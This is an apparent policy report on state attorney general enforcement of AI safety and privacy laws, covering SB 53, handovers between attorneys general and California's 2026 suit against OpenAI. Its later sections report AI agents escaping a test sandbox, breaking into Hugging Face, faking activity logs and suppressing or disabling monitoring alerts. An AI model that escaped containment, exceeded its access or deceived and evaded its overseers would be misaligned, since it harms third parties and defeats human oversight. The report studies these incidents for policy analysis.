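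The most likely reason Texas began enforcing its biometric law is a settlement in Illinois, where a similar law lets consumers sue. Facebook settled a class action under the Illinois law for $650 million in 2021. Texas sued Facebook shortly afterward, when the Illinois case had already shown that the company would pay a large sum over the same kind of conduct. Six weeks after the Texas suit, Wieber, Randall and Murin (2022), in *Texas AG*, warned companies that the large Illinois settlements could lead AGs to use other "seemingly dormant" biometric laws.

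Attorney General Ken Paxton filed the suit on the first day of early voting in the March 2022 primary, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Facebook's parent company* (2022). He faced three prominent Republican challengers and announced the suit in a town that one of them, Louie Gohmert, represented in Congress. Paxton denied any connection to the election and said his office had long planned the suit.

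The election may explain when Texas sued, but it explains less well why Texas chose this law and this company. Paxton had been AG since 2015 and had won re-election in 2018 without using the biometric law, although that year's primary was uncontested. The Illinois settlement was new in 2021, as was Facebook's decision that November to shut down its facial recognition system. The shutdown came after most of the alleged harm, so it can't have been the aim of the suit. One case is not enough to measure how much each of these factors mattered.

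Texas also had a great deal to gain, since at $25,000 per violation, a million unlawful face scans would expose a company to $25 billion in penalties. Paxton said the total could reach hundreds of billions. The case was still risky, and Keller Postman, one of the private law firms Texas hired for it, said its lawyers had to develop new approaches because nobody had tried to enforce the law before. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The Texas Attorney General's Office called it the largest settlement ever obtained by a single state. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, praised the suit but considered it an outlier.

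SB 53 offers neither of these incentives. An AG would need to prove 1,400 violations, each penalized at the maximum, to recover as much as Texas did. And since private citizens can't sue for SB 53's penalties or enforce the RAISE Act, an AG can't look to a class action under either law for evidence that a developer is likely to pay. The closest substitute would be a lawsuit by an employee who suffered retaliation, or by someone a model injured, if the suit made a company's internal documents public.

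### Three explanations for a law without cases

A lack of public enforcement may mean that companies are obeying the law. Vermont's data broker law offers an unusual chance to test this because its registry is public and other states keep registries of the same industry. *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025), by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared the registries of Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon as they stood in April 2025. It found 750 data brokers in total, 309 of which were missing from Vermont's registry.

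Some of the 309 probably had no duty to register. The groups note that the states define data brokers differently and that a company may have changed its business. Dozens of the missing companies appear only in a California registry covering 2020 to 2023. But Vermont Assistant AG Todd Daloz gave an even less favorable estimate. He told legislators at a January 2026 hearing that 400 to 500 brokers had registered and that about twice as many should have, according to a transcript from Golden Dome VT (2026).

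Seven years after the law took effect, roughly half of the industry may have been ignoring its simplest requirement, which was to register. Compliance wasn't expensive. Kriger, who worked on the original law as an assistant attorney general in Vermont, said that companies had to do little more than document that they existed, but that data brokers didn't want people to know about them. The penalty for not registering was $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year, and some companies may have been willing to pay that to avoid attention.

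A lack of lawsuits can also mean the AG's office is resolving cases privately. Another assistant AG, James Layman, described at the hearing how this works in Vermont. The office sends a company a subpoena with an explanation of the law and questions about what data the company collects. Some companies reply within minutes, either to explain why the law doesn't cover them or to apologize and register. Others never answer. The office learned from news reports about one company that sold data about airline customers. The company argued that it wasn't a data broker, but it paid a penalty and signed a promise to register. Layman said the office could sue a company that refused to comply, but that suing took time and was not the preferred solution.

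A count of lawsuits would leave out all of this work and much of what happened under California's general privacy law. The attorney general began sending warning letters under that law in July 2020 but did not announce the first penalty, against the retailer Sephora, until August 2022.

The least favorable explanation is that nobody is looking for violations. Vermont's early audits checked only whether previously registered companies were still registered, so they could not find companies that had never registered. By the January 2026 hearing, the office was reviewing other states' lists of brokers, much as the two advocacy groups had done the year before. Washington's AG asked for more privacy staff in the August 2026 report, which suggests the office thinks it could find more violations.

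Advocates and industry disagree about how serious this problem is. Kara Williams, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told GeekWire that AGs have too little staff and money to enforce privacy laws alone, and that consumers should be able to sue as well. Rose Feliciano of TechNet, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, contrasted laws meant to achieve compliance and clear enforcement with laws meant to punish. The Texas and Vermont records support Williams on the narrower question of whether an AG will find and pursue violations without help. The Texas AG sued only after private plaintiffs had won in Illinois, and Vermont's Clearview suit and airline data settlement both followed press coverage.

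These explanations can overlap, and an office that looks for violations may find the law too weak to use. Kriger said that once Vermont began enforcing its law, staff quickly realized that it fined companies for failing to register but not for filing incorrect or overly vague information. SB 53 penalizes false statements, but vague frameworks could cause a similar problem.

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need an independent test of compliance, such as the registry comparison, and a count of the AG's letters, subpoenas and closed investigations. If most companies pass the test, there may be little to enforce. If many fail, the office is probably enforcing the law privately if it has sent hundreds of letters, and probably isn't looking for violations if it has sent almost none. Washington's legislature has ordered part of such a count for a different statute, its 2023 health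 data law. The Revised Code of Washington's *Review of enforcement actions under the Washington my health my data act* (2026) requires a legislative committee to report the number of enforcement actions.

SB 53 doesn't require California's attorney general to publish any such count, only the annual summary of whistleblower reports. Outsiders can check whether a developer has published a framework and a transparency report for each new model, but not whether it reported every incident to the state or whether its staff follow the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already complained about one company.

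### Eleven months without a case

At the end of November 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, apparently without a public lawsuit. A simple model shows how little can be learned from that. Suppose that the chance of a first case is the same every month, and that the average wait for one is m years. The probability that no case has appeared after t years is then:

P(no case) = exp(−t/m)

If AGs start using laws like SB 53 fairly soon, after an average wait of 3 years, the probability of no public enforcement in the first 11 months (0.917 years) is exp(−0.917/3), or about 74%. The probability is about 93% with an average wait of 13 years, roughly the Texas gap counted from 2009, and about 96% with the full Texas gap of 20 years and 5 months. A first year without public enforcement is therefore likely under all three assumptions.

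Someone who initially thought average waits of 3 and 13 years were equally likely should, after 11 months without public enforcement, raise the probability of the longer average only slightly, from 50% to about 56% (0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.74)). If there were still no public enforcement after five years, at the end of 2030, the same calculation would give about 78%.

The four older laws provide too little data to show which average wait is realistic. Together they were in force for about 38 years, counting each law until its first case or, if it has had none, until December 2026. Two of the four have had a first case, which implies an average wait of about 19 years. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 years to about 160, even before allowing for how the sample was picked.

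The assumption of a constant chance is also unrealistic. Investigations take months or years, so an AG who found a violation in SB 53's first week might still not have sued by November. The early lack of public enforcement is therefore even less informative. The chance can also rise suddenly, as it did in Vermont after the press exposed Clearview. California's AG has far fewer large frontier developers to sue than Vermont's AG has data brokers, but a serious accident at one developer would attract much more attention than a data broker's failure to register.

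## What happens to cases when the office changes hands

A lawsuit against a large technology company can last longer than an AG's four-year term, so the AG who files it may not be the one who finishes it. A change of AG is also a rough experiment, because the state, the law, the company and most of the evidence stay the same. If the office changes party too, researchers can look for partisan influence, which is hard to isolate in studies of joint lawsuits. The comparison is far from perfect, because a court ruling may come around the same time as the new AG. Outsiders can also follow only the cases that the previous AG made public.

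### What binds a new attorney general

When an AG sues a company, the plaintiff is normally the state, so the case continues after the AG leaves office. The new AG is also bound by whatever the previous one agreed to.

Signed settlements bind the next AG most firmly. A company usually pays in exchange for a release, which is the state's promise not to sue again over the same conduct, and the state must keep that promise whoever holds the office. An AG who has lost an election could therefore settle for little money in the last few weeks and prevent a tougher successor from pursuing the case. WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026) advised companies to review their pending investigations and settlement negotiations during the transition. A company that expects harsher treatment in January has an obvious reason to settle before then, though WilmerHale didn't tell companies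 to hurry.

Court orders also stay in force after the AG who won them leaves office, and only a judge can change them. But the new AG decides how closely to check that the company is obeying, so an injunction can lose much of its effect.

Filing deadlines keep running when a new AG takes office. In 2021 a federal judge dismissed an antitrust suit that New York and most other states had brought against Facebook, because the states had waited years after the company bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. By then New York had its third AG since the Instagram purchase. SB 53's deadline may be only one year. Even under the UCL's four-year limit, an AG who took office in January 2031 would generally be too late to sue over a developer's conduct in 2026. A company under investigation sometimes signs a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline, and a successor can rely on that agreement.

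AGs who investigate together usually agree to share documents and keep them confidential, but each state can normally leave when it likes. The effect of a state leaving depends on how the states sued. Texas and Florida are suing the Food and Drug Administration together over an abortion drug, and Scarcella and Wiessner (2026), in *Factbox-Democratic attorney general wins could reshape US lawsuits on abortion*, note that Florida could carry on alone if Texas withdrew. The eight AGs who sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 filed separately. Their complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. If Iowa dropped its case, the other seven would continue, but none of those states could pursue Iowa's claims.

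Career staff can help keep a case going under a new AG, because they know the evidence and the AG needs their advice. Their job protection varies by state. California's deputy attorneys general are civil servants, so a new AG can't simply replace them. In Virginia, Republican Jason Miyares dismissed about 30 employees, including 17 lawyers, as he took over from a Democrat in January 2022.

Until a lawsuit is filed, a new AG can abandon almost anything a predecessor started. They can close an investigation, leave a finished complaint unfiled, change the office's priorities or dissolve a special unit. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Iowa's Republican AG, Brenna Bird, joined 14 other states in demanding answers from OpenAI (NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Iowa, 14 Other States Asking for Transparency, Accountability, From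 Open AI* (2026)), but her successor has no duty to review the company's reply.

Dropping a lawsuit is more visible, since the AG has to file a notice or ask the judge's permission. The state can often sue again if the filing deadline hasn't passed. An election can slow a case before a new AG takes office. According to Scarcella and Wiessner, a federal judge in Georgia paused a dispute over the state's congressional map two days after the November 2026 election, citing "impending changes" in the AG's office.

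### Handovers in earlier technology cases

| Case | Change of party | What the new leadership did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft antitrust, California | Republican to Democrat, January 1999 | Continued, and refused the 2001 settlement |
| Microsoft antitrust, New York | Republican to Democrat, January 1999 | Continued, then settled in 2001 |
| Microsoft antitrust, Utah | Democrat to Republican, January 2001 | Continued, and refused the 2001 settlement |
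| Google search antitrust, Virginia | Democrat to Republican, January 2022 | Continued |
| Google search antitrust, Iowa | Democrat to Republican, January 2023 | Continued |
| Google search antitrust, Arizona | Republican to Democrat, January 2023 | Continued |
| Coinbase registration, federal | Democrat to Republican, January 2025 | Dropped in February 2025 |

The attorney general's office changed party in both California and New York during the Microsoft case. The US Justice Department and about 20 states sued in May 1998, accusing Microsoft of illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system. Republicans Dan Lungren of California and Dennis Vacco of New York were among the AGs who filed. Democrats Bill Lockyer and Eliot Spitzer replaced them during the trial, and both continued the case.

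When the Justice Department agreed to settle in November 2001, Spitzer and eight other AGs accepted the deal. Lockyer and eight others refused it and asked the judge for stricter terms, with little success. Party doesn't explain the split, since Spitzer and Lockyer were both Democrats and each group had seven Democrats and two Republicans. A state can also leave a case without a change of AG. South Carolina's Charlie Condon, a Republican who had just won re-election, withdrew in December 1998.

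The federal position changed more. The Justice Department won an order to split Microsoft in two under President Clinton, then stopped seeking a breakup under President George W. Bush. An appeals court threw out the order in June 2001, before the department changed its position, so the ruling may have contributed to the change as well as the election. The new leadership might have wanted a milder remedy anyway, and no one can tell from the record how much of the change was due to the court.

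A bipartisan group of states sued Google in December 2020 over its dominance of internet search. The attorney general's offices in Iowa and Arizona later changed party in the same month, in opposite directions, and both states stayed in the case until a judge ruled against Google in 2024 and ordered remedies in 2025. But staying took little effort, because other states shared the work and the Justice Department was pressing a parallel case that three administrations supported.

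Virginia's attorney general's office changed party again in January 2026, when Democrat Jay Jones replaced Miyares. Jones soon withdrew the state's support for an agreement with the Trump administration to end in-state college tuition for some immigrants. But his office kept defending a Virginia law limiting children's time on social media, which the industry group NetChoice had challenged while Miyares was in office. Jones also inherited Virginia's part in the states' 2023 suit against Meta over children's safety. Meta agreed to settle in August 2026, for $18 billion according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). This fits the earlier statistical research, which found that AGs split by party over federal policy and cooperated against companies.

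Every state case in the table survived, but the table probably makes continuity look more common than it is, because these were famous cases with many plaintiffs. Few people would notice if a new AG dismissed a small suit that only one state had brought. The clearest examples of technology cases that ended after a change of party are federal. The Justice Department dropped its challenge to California's net neutrality law in February 2021, less than three weeks after President Biden took office.

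The Coinbase case is closer to one under the AI laws. In June 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for operating without registering. President Trump, who had campaigned with the industry's support, took office in January 2025, and the SEC dropped the case the next month without collecting a penalty. It said it wanted to reform its approach to the industry and was not judging the merits of its claims. The SEC's members are appointed, so they don't answer to voters as an AG does. Still, the main accusation was that Coinbase had ignored a regulatory duty, and new leaders who disliked that duty could drop the case without appearing to abandon any victims.

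### The November 2026 elections

Neither California nor New York changed attorneys general. In California, Democrat Rob Bonta beat Republican Michael Gates 63.6% to 36.4% in a partial count on election night (Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026)). Gates had briefly been a senior official in the Trump Justice Department (Law360's *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*), so his victory would have been a strong test of whether SB 53 enforcement depends on party. About two weeks after the election, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could endanger the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

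Letitia James won a third term as New York's attorney general, defeating Republican Saritha Komatireddy with more than 65% of the vote in early returns (WAMC, *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term*, 2026). Her new term begins on January 1, 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, so she could oversee the act's first four years.

A handover is still likely to matter in California. The two-term limit means Bonta must leave by January 2031, a little over four years after suing OpenAI. The states' search case against Google took almost five years from complaint to remedies. If the OpenAI suit takes as long, his successor will decide whether to settle it or appeal. A handover could come sooner if an AG resigns for another job. California's governor would then choose a replacement, subject to the legislature's approval, as happened when Bonta first got the job in 2021.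 In New York, the legislature would choose.

Democrats took the attorney general's office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, giving them 29 AGs to the Republicans' 22, by WilmerHale's count. Eleven new AGs take office in January. Voters rarely split their tickets, and strong Democratic candidates for the US Senate helped the party's other candidates, so the results are weak evidence of what voters wanted from an AG, and even weaker evidence of what they wanted on AI.

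Two of the five states have open lawsuits against OpenAI. Bird and Kansas AG Kris Kobach filed theirs 20 days before the election, and both narrowly lost that election, Bird by 51% to 49%. The office stayed with the same party in the other six states in the October group and in Florida, where Republican AG James Uthmeier had sued OpenAI in June and won a new term in November.

In Kansas, Democrat Chris Mann plans to review all of Kobach's lawsuits (Rosenzweig-Ziff (2026), in *Democratic wins in state AG races give Trump a new headache*). Mann also wants to make the office nonpartisan and has appointed transition advisers from both parties, which would be consistent with keeping a bipartisan consumer case. In Iowa, Democrat Nate Willems promised to revive the consumer protection division and said the office should not focus on "political lawsuits or national politics" (Nelson (2026), in *Nate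 Willems For Iowa Attorney General*). The OpenAI suit could count as either consumer protection or national politics. It belongs to a national campaign against a California company, but Willems will probably keep it because it is in an Iowa court, under Iowa's consumer fraud law, over harm to Iowans.

The Texas result may matter more for AI companies in the long run. Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits the country's largest Republican-led AG office and sole authority to enforce the state's AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Johnson told Rosenzweig-Ziff about plans to focus on antitrust and consumer protection and to rebuild a staff depleted under Ken Paxton. Rebuilding could delay new cases even if Johnson wants them.

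WilmerHale found "a degree of AI skepticism" among many incoming AGs, but it was mostly about prices, privacy, scams and children's safety. In Kansas, the Johnson County Post asked readers what to raise with the candidates, and its question on AI was about scams (*Kansas Attorney General candidates on the issues*, 2026). These campaign themes give a new AG a reason to pursue a company whose chatbot misleads customers, but they are little help in predicting whether the same AG would care about a developer's unpublished risk assessment.

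### A frontier safety case without injured consumers

Bipartisan consumer cases should survive these changes fairly well. In NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026), WilmerHale partner Swain Wood predicted more bipartisan coalitions on economic issues, citing the tobacco and opioid settlements. Wood advises companies facing such coalitions, but the handovers in the Google case support his prediction. New Democratic AGs in closely divided states also have reason to choose popular cases because they can expect difficult re-election campaigns.

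A suit over an ignored frontier AI framework would lack much of what protects those cases. Iowa's complaint cites parents who blame ChatGPT for a child's death, and Willems would have to explain to people like them why the state was dropping the case. If a developer skipped a promised test and nothing went wrong, dropping the case would disappoint safety advocates, but there would be no identifiable victim. Less money would also be at stake, and no AG from another state could continue an SB 53 claim. An unfinished investigation would be the most vulnerable, since a successor could close it without the public ever learning that it existed.

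There are still reasons to expect some continuity. The 15 states that questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, a frontier safety failure, did so before anyone had shown harm to consumers, although a letter commits an office to very little. A future Democratic AG in California would also have partisan reasons to defend a law passed by Democrats. And an AG can make a safety claim harder to abandon by attaching it to a consumer claim, as Bonta did by combining alleged deception with danger to the public. A successor who kept the more popular consumer claim would still have the safety claim in court, but could give it up in a settlement.

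The October lawsuits may soon show whether new attorneys general keep their predecessors' frontier safety claims. In some of them, states ask courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Willems or Mann could inherit that demand and drop it while keeping the claims about children. Because the state, court and defendant would be unchanged, that choice would be better evidence of how a change of office affects frontier safety enforcement than the survival of the Microsoft and Google cases, although OpenAI's bargaining and the weakness of a novel legal demand could also explain it.

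## What attorneys general did about frontier AI risks in 2026

Two disputes about frontier AI safety publicly reached attorneys general during SB 53's first year, and both concerned OpenAI. In February, a watchdog group accused the company of ignoring its own safety framework, and in July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken no public action over the framework. He sued over the break-in in November, and his complaint leads with laws much older than SB 53.

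### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the Preparedness Framework, the document in which OpenAI classifies risks and promises safeguards. The framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

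OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said it had found no such autonomy in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

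This is in some ways an easy case for an attorney general, because OpenAI wrote and published the rule itself and nobody has to prove that the model hurt anyone. The hard part is persuading a judge that the Midas Project reads the framework correctly. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers a company's statements about risk and compliance, not a failure to follow its framework, so an honest misreading wouldn't clearly excuse OpenAI. Still, a judge might hesitate to penalize a company for choosing one reasonable reading of an unclear sentence.

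OpenAI had explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model, which helps the company show that it was being open. But the framework's original wording still applies unless the explanation changed what the framework required, in which case SB 53 obliged OpenAI to publish the revised framework and justify the change within 30 days.

The AG's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, including the new ones on AI transparency and safety, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Almost ten months later, it has taken no public action. Bonta may have found the complaint weak, may still be looking into it, or may have decided it wasn't worth the effort. A single release that broke one promise might count as one violation, with a penalty of at most $1 million, and the office would have to spend months arguing about a few words against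 a company that can afford excellent lawyers. The complaint also involved neither the severe violation nor the large settlement that drew AGs into the multistate cases Provost studied.

If California's general one-year limit on suits for penalties applies to SB 53, Bonta has until about February 2027 to sue over the release, unless OpenAI has agreed to pause the deadline or a court treats the violation as continuing.

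### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

In the state's view, SB 53 did not require a report of the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a July report by the public broadcaster KQED, had reached the same conclusion. It said the duty to report covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic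 harm, and it noted that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

The statute covers slightly more than that, because its item on deceptive models doesn't require an injury and excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's test measured how well the models could hack. According to Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. An AG could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because OpenAI didn't design its test to provoke the faking.

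He would then have to show that the deception revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk. He would also be contradicting the state agency that receives the reports. Courts don't have to accept the agency's reading, but OpenAI would quote it and could reasonably argue that it couldn't have known about a duty that the responsible official thought did not exist.

Other statements at the hearing suggested that the law was not keeping the state informed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious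 interest in being proved right, but the audits could plausibly have given the state information about OpenAI's testing before July. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, said in August that California should amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards.

Most of what the public learned came from companies and from researchers to whom OpenAI had given access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a detailed account in late August. It covered only 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. An AG deciding whether to sue would want to know those things, and a subpoena was the most direct way to find out.

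### Investigations in Republican states and in California

Fifteen Republican AGs wrote to OpenAI about the incident. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the other signers, from the South (Texas, Florida, Alabama, Oklahoma and South Carolina), the Midwest (Iowa, Kansas, Indiana, Missouri and Nebraska) and the West (Utah, Idaho, Montana and Alaska). They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe.

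The demand to preserve records matters most in practice, because destroying documents after receiving it would seriously hurt OpenAI in any later lawsuit. The demand to stop testing is not binding unless a court orders OpenAI to comply.

California, New York and Illinois, the three states that have enacted similar frontier AI laws, did not sign the letter. The signers relied instead on consumer protection and data privacy laws, which fit the incident imperfectly. Pennsylvania's announcement describes the model as one that OpenAI "released", but the agents were running in an internal test, and no customer had bought or used them. To make a consumer case, an AG would need to connect the incident to something OpenAI had told its customers about safety, or show that the break-in exposed people's personal data.

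No Democrat signed the letter, although the earlier research would predict bipartisan support because the target was a company. This could mean that the two parties disagreed about OpenAI, but it could just as easily reflect who organized the letter and whom they asked to sign. Bonta soon made similar complaints, and his eventual demands closely resemble the Republicans'.

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September, about seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, and served a subpoena on September 30. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described California as the latest to subpoena the company, which implies that at least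 one other authority had already done so.

Bonta's announcement contrasts with his office's answer about the Midas Project in February, when it would not confirm whether an investigation existed. An AG can evidently announce an investigation when that seems useful. The office had good reasons to announce this one, because the break-in was already public and people wanted to know what the state was doing. A complaint about the wording of a framework created no such pressure. Publicly known investigations are therefore probably more dramatic than an office's investigations overall.

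New York's attorney general, Letitia James, could not yet use the RAISE Act. The act has the same list of critical safety incidents as California's law, so if a similar break-in happened next year, it would again be unclear whether the developer had to report it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the break-in was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed protections to test them, and put them in an environment with exploitable flaws. According to the complaint, OpenAI then spent several weeks ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the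 break-in only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta contends that OpenAI had meanwhile assured customers and the public that it tested its models securely and monitored them closely.

According to the complaint, the break-in was not an isolated case. OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office learned that number through its own investigation. It might never have learned it through SB 53's reporting system, because the law requires companies to report losing control of a model only when this causes death or injury.

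Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the September 30 subpoena, which is very fast for a case of this size. If Bonta's account is right, suing early made sense, because a judge can order a defendant to hand over evidence and punish it for refusing. But companies often negotiate for months over what a subpoena covers, so limited early answers do not prove that OpenAI was hiding something.

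In the lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) by making deceptive promises about safety, and that it created a public nuisance by endangering people who never dealt with the company. The California Attorney General's press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Bonta is asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He is also seeking civil penalties.

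The deception claim is the more conventional of the two. Bonta has to identify statements OpenAI made about its testing and show that they were likely to mislead people. For the nuisance claim, he has to persuade a court that poorly contained experiments interfere with a right the whole public shares, even though the known victims were particular organizations. In the complaint, Bonta warns of agents interfering with power grids, hospitals and banks (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Those harms have not happened, and although a court can order a defendant to stop something dangerous before it causes a disaster, Bonta will need evidence that the danger continues.

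Some of the evidence Bonta cites comes from OpenAI. In early October, the company disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

OpenAI could answer that dangerous tests are part of being careful. It had turned off its models' safety filters to measure accurately how well they could hack, and a company can't assess that risk by testing only with the filters on. SB 53 also requires large developers to test for catastrophic risk. This is a good argument against banning such tests, but it is much weaker against Bonta's complaint, which is mostly about poor containment and inattentive monitoring.

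### OpenAI's claim that Bonta singled it out

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

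He is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, according to Mission Local. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, Johnson reports. A group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL four days before Bonta filed his suit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents from several companies trying to enter a university library, an Australian health database and other systems. One of the nonprofits' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

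But Bonta had reasons to start with OpenAI apart from any hostility to the company, with which he had negotiated an agreement over its restructuring in 2025. The Hugging Face break-in involved hundreds of agents and a known victim. He also says OpenAI resisted his subpoenas, and he has made no similar public accusation against the other companies. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported in September that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well.

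A more serious version of OpenAI's objection is that companies may volunteer less about incidents the law doesn't require them to report if an AG uses what they volunteer as evidence. KQED observed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that other companies' silence did not mean they had none. An AG who sues only the companies that disclose will make silence look safer. The effect may be modest in this case, because Hugging Face had found and announced the break-in before OpenAI said anything, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. That reasoning doesn't apply to the 80 other incidents, and a company that hasn't yet received a subpoena could learn from this case to write less down.

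### Whether the lawsuit uses SB 53

The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the UCL and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. Neither the title page nor his opening summary of the case mentions SB 53, and press coverage describes only the UCL and nuisance claims, so SB 53 is not one of the headline claims. The complaint could still rely on SB 53 through the UCL's ban on "unlawful" practices without citing it on the title page. No other public lawsuit or settlement under SB 53 is known as of early December 2026.

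Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which resembles conduct that SB 53 penalizes. SB 53 also requires a company's framework to address catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that they will get around oversight. If Bonta has left SB 53 out entirely, some of the possible explanations are more convincing than others.

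The state's narrow reading of the incident definition explains why Bonta might not sue OpenAI for failing to report the break-in, but not why he would ignore the rules on frameworks and false statements, which apply even without a reportable incident. The difficulty of proving a violation of those rules may matter more. SB 53's rule against false statements applies to claims about catastrophic risk, so Bonta would have to connect OpenAI's assurances about secure testing to the possibility of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. He would also have to show that any "internal policy" OpenAI broke was part of its published framework. Under the UCL, he can prove that an assurance was misleading without showing either.

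Bonta has a strong reason to use the older laws, because his main aim is to make OpenAI change how it tests models and SB 53 doesn't list an injunction among the AG's remedies. That doesn't explain why he left SB 53 out of the complaint. An AG can normally bring several claims together, so he could have asked for an injunction under the UCL and penalties under SB 53 in the same case.

Caution about an untested law is a less persuasive explanation for leaving out SB 53, because an AG who simply wanted to avoid uncertainty would have sued for deception alone. No court has interpreted SB 53, and adding a claim under it would give OpenAI more to dispute before trial. But the claim that an AI company's experiments are a public nuisance is at least as new, and Oklahoma's opioid lawsuit shows how badly a novel nuisance claim can end.

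Bonta may also have wanted to avoid a fight with the federal government. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directs the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a penalty under SB 53 would give the department a specific enforcement action to challenge. OpenAI might argue that parts of SB 53 violate free speech. The UCL and public nuisance law apply to every industry, so they are harder to portray as AI regulation. This explanation is plausible, but no public evidence shows that these concerns influenced Bonta, and he has political reasons to defend a Democratic law against a Republican administration.

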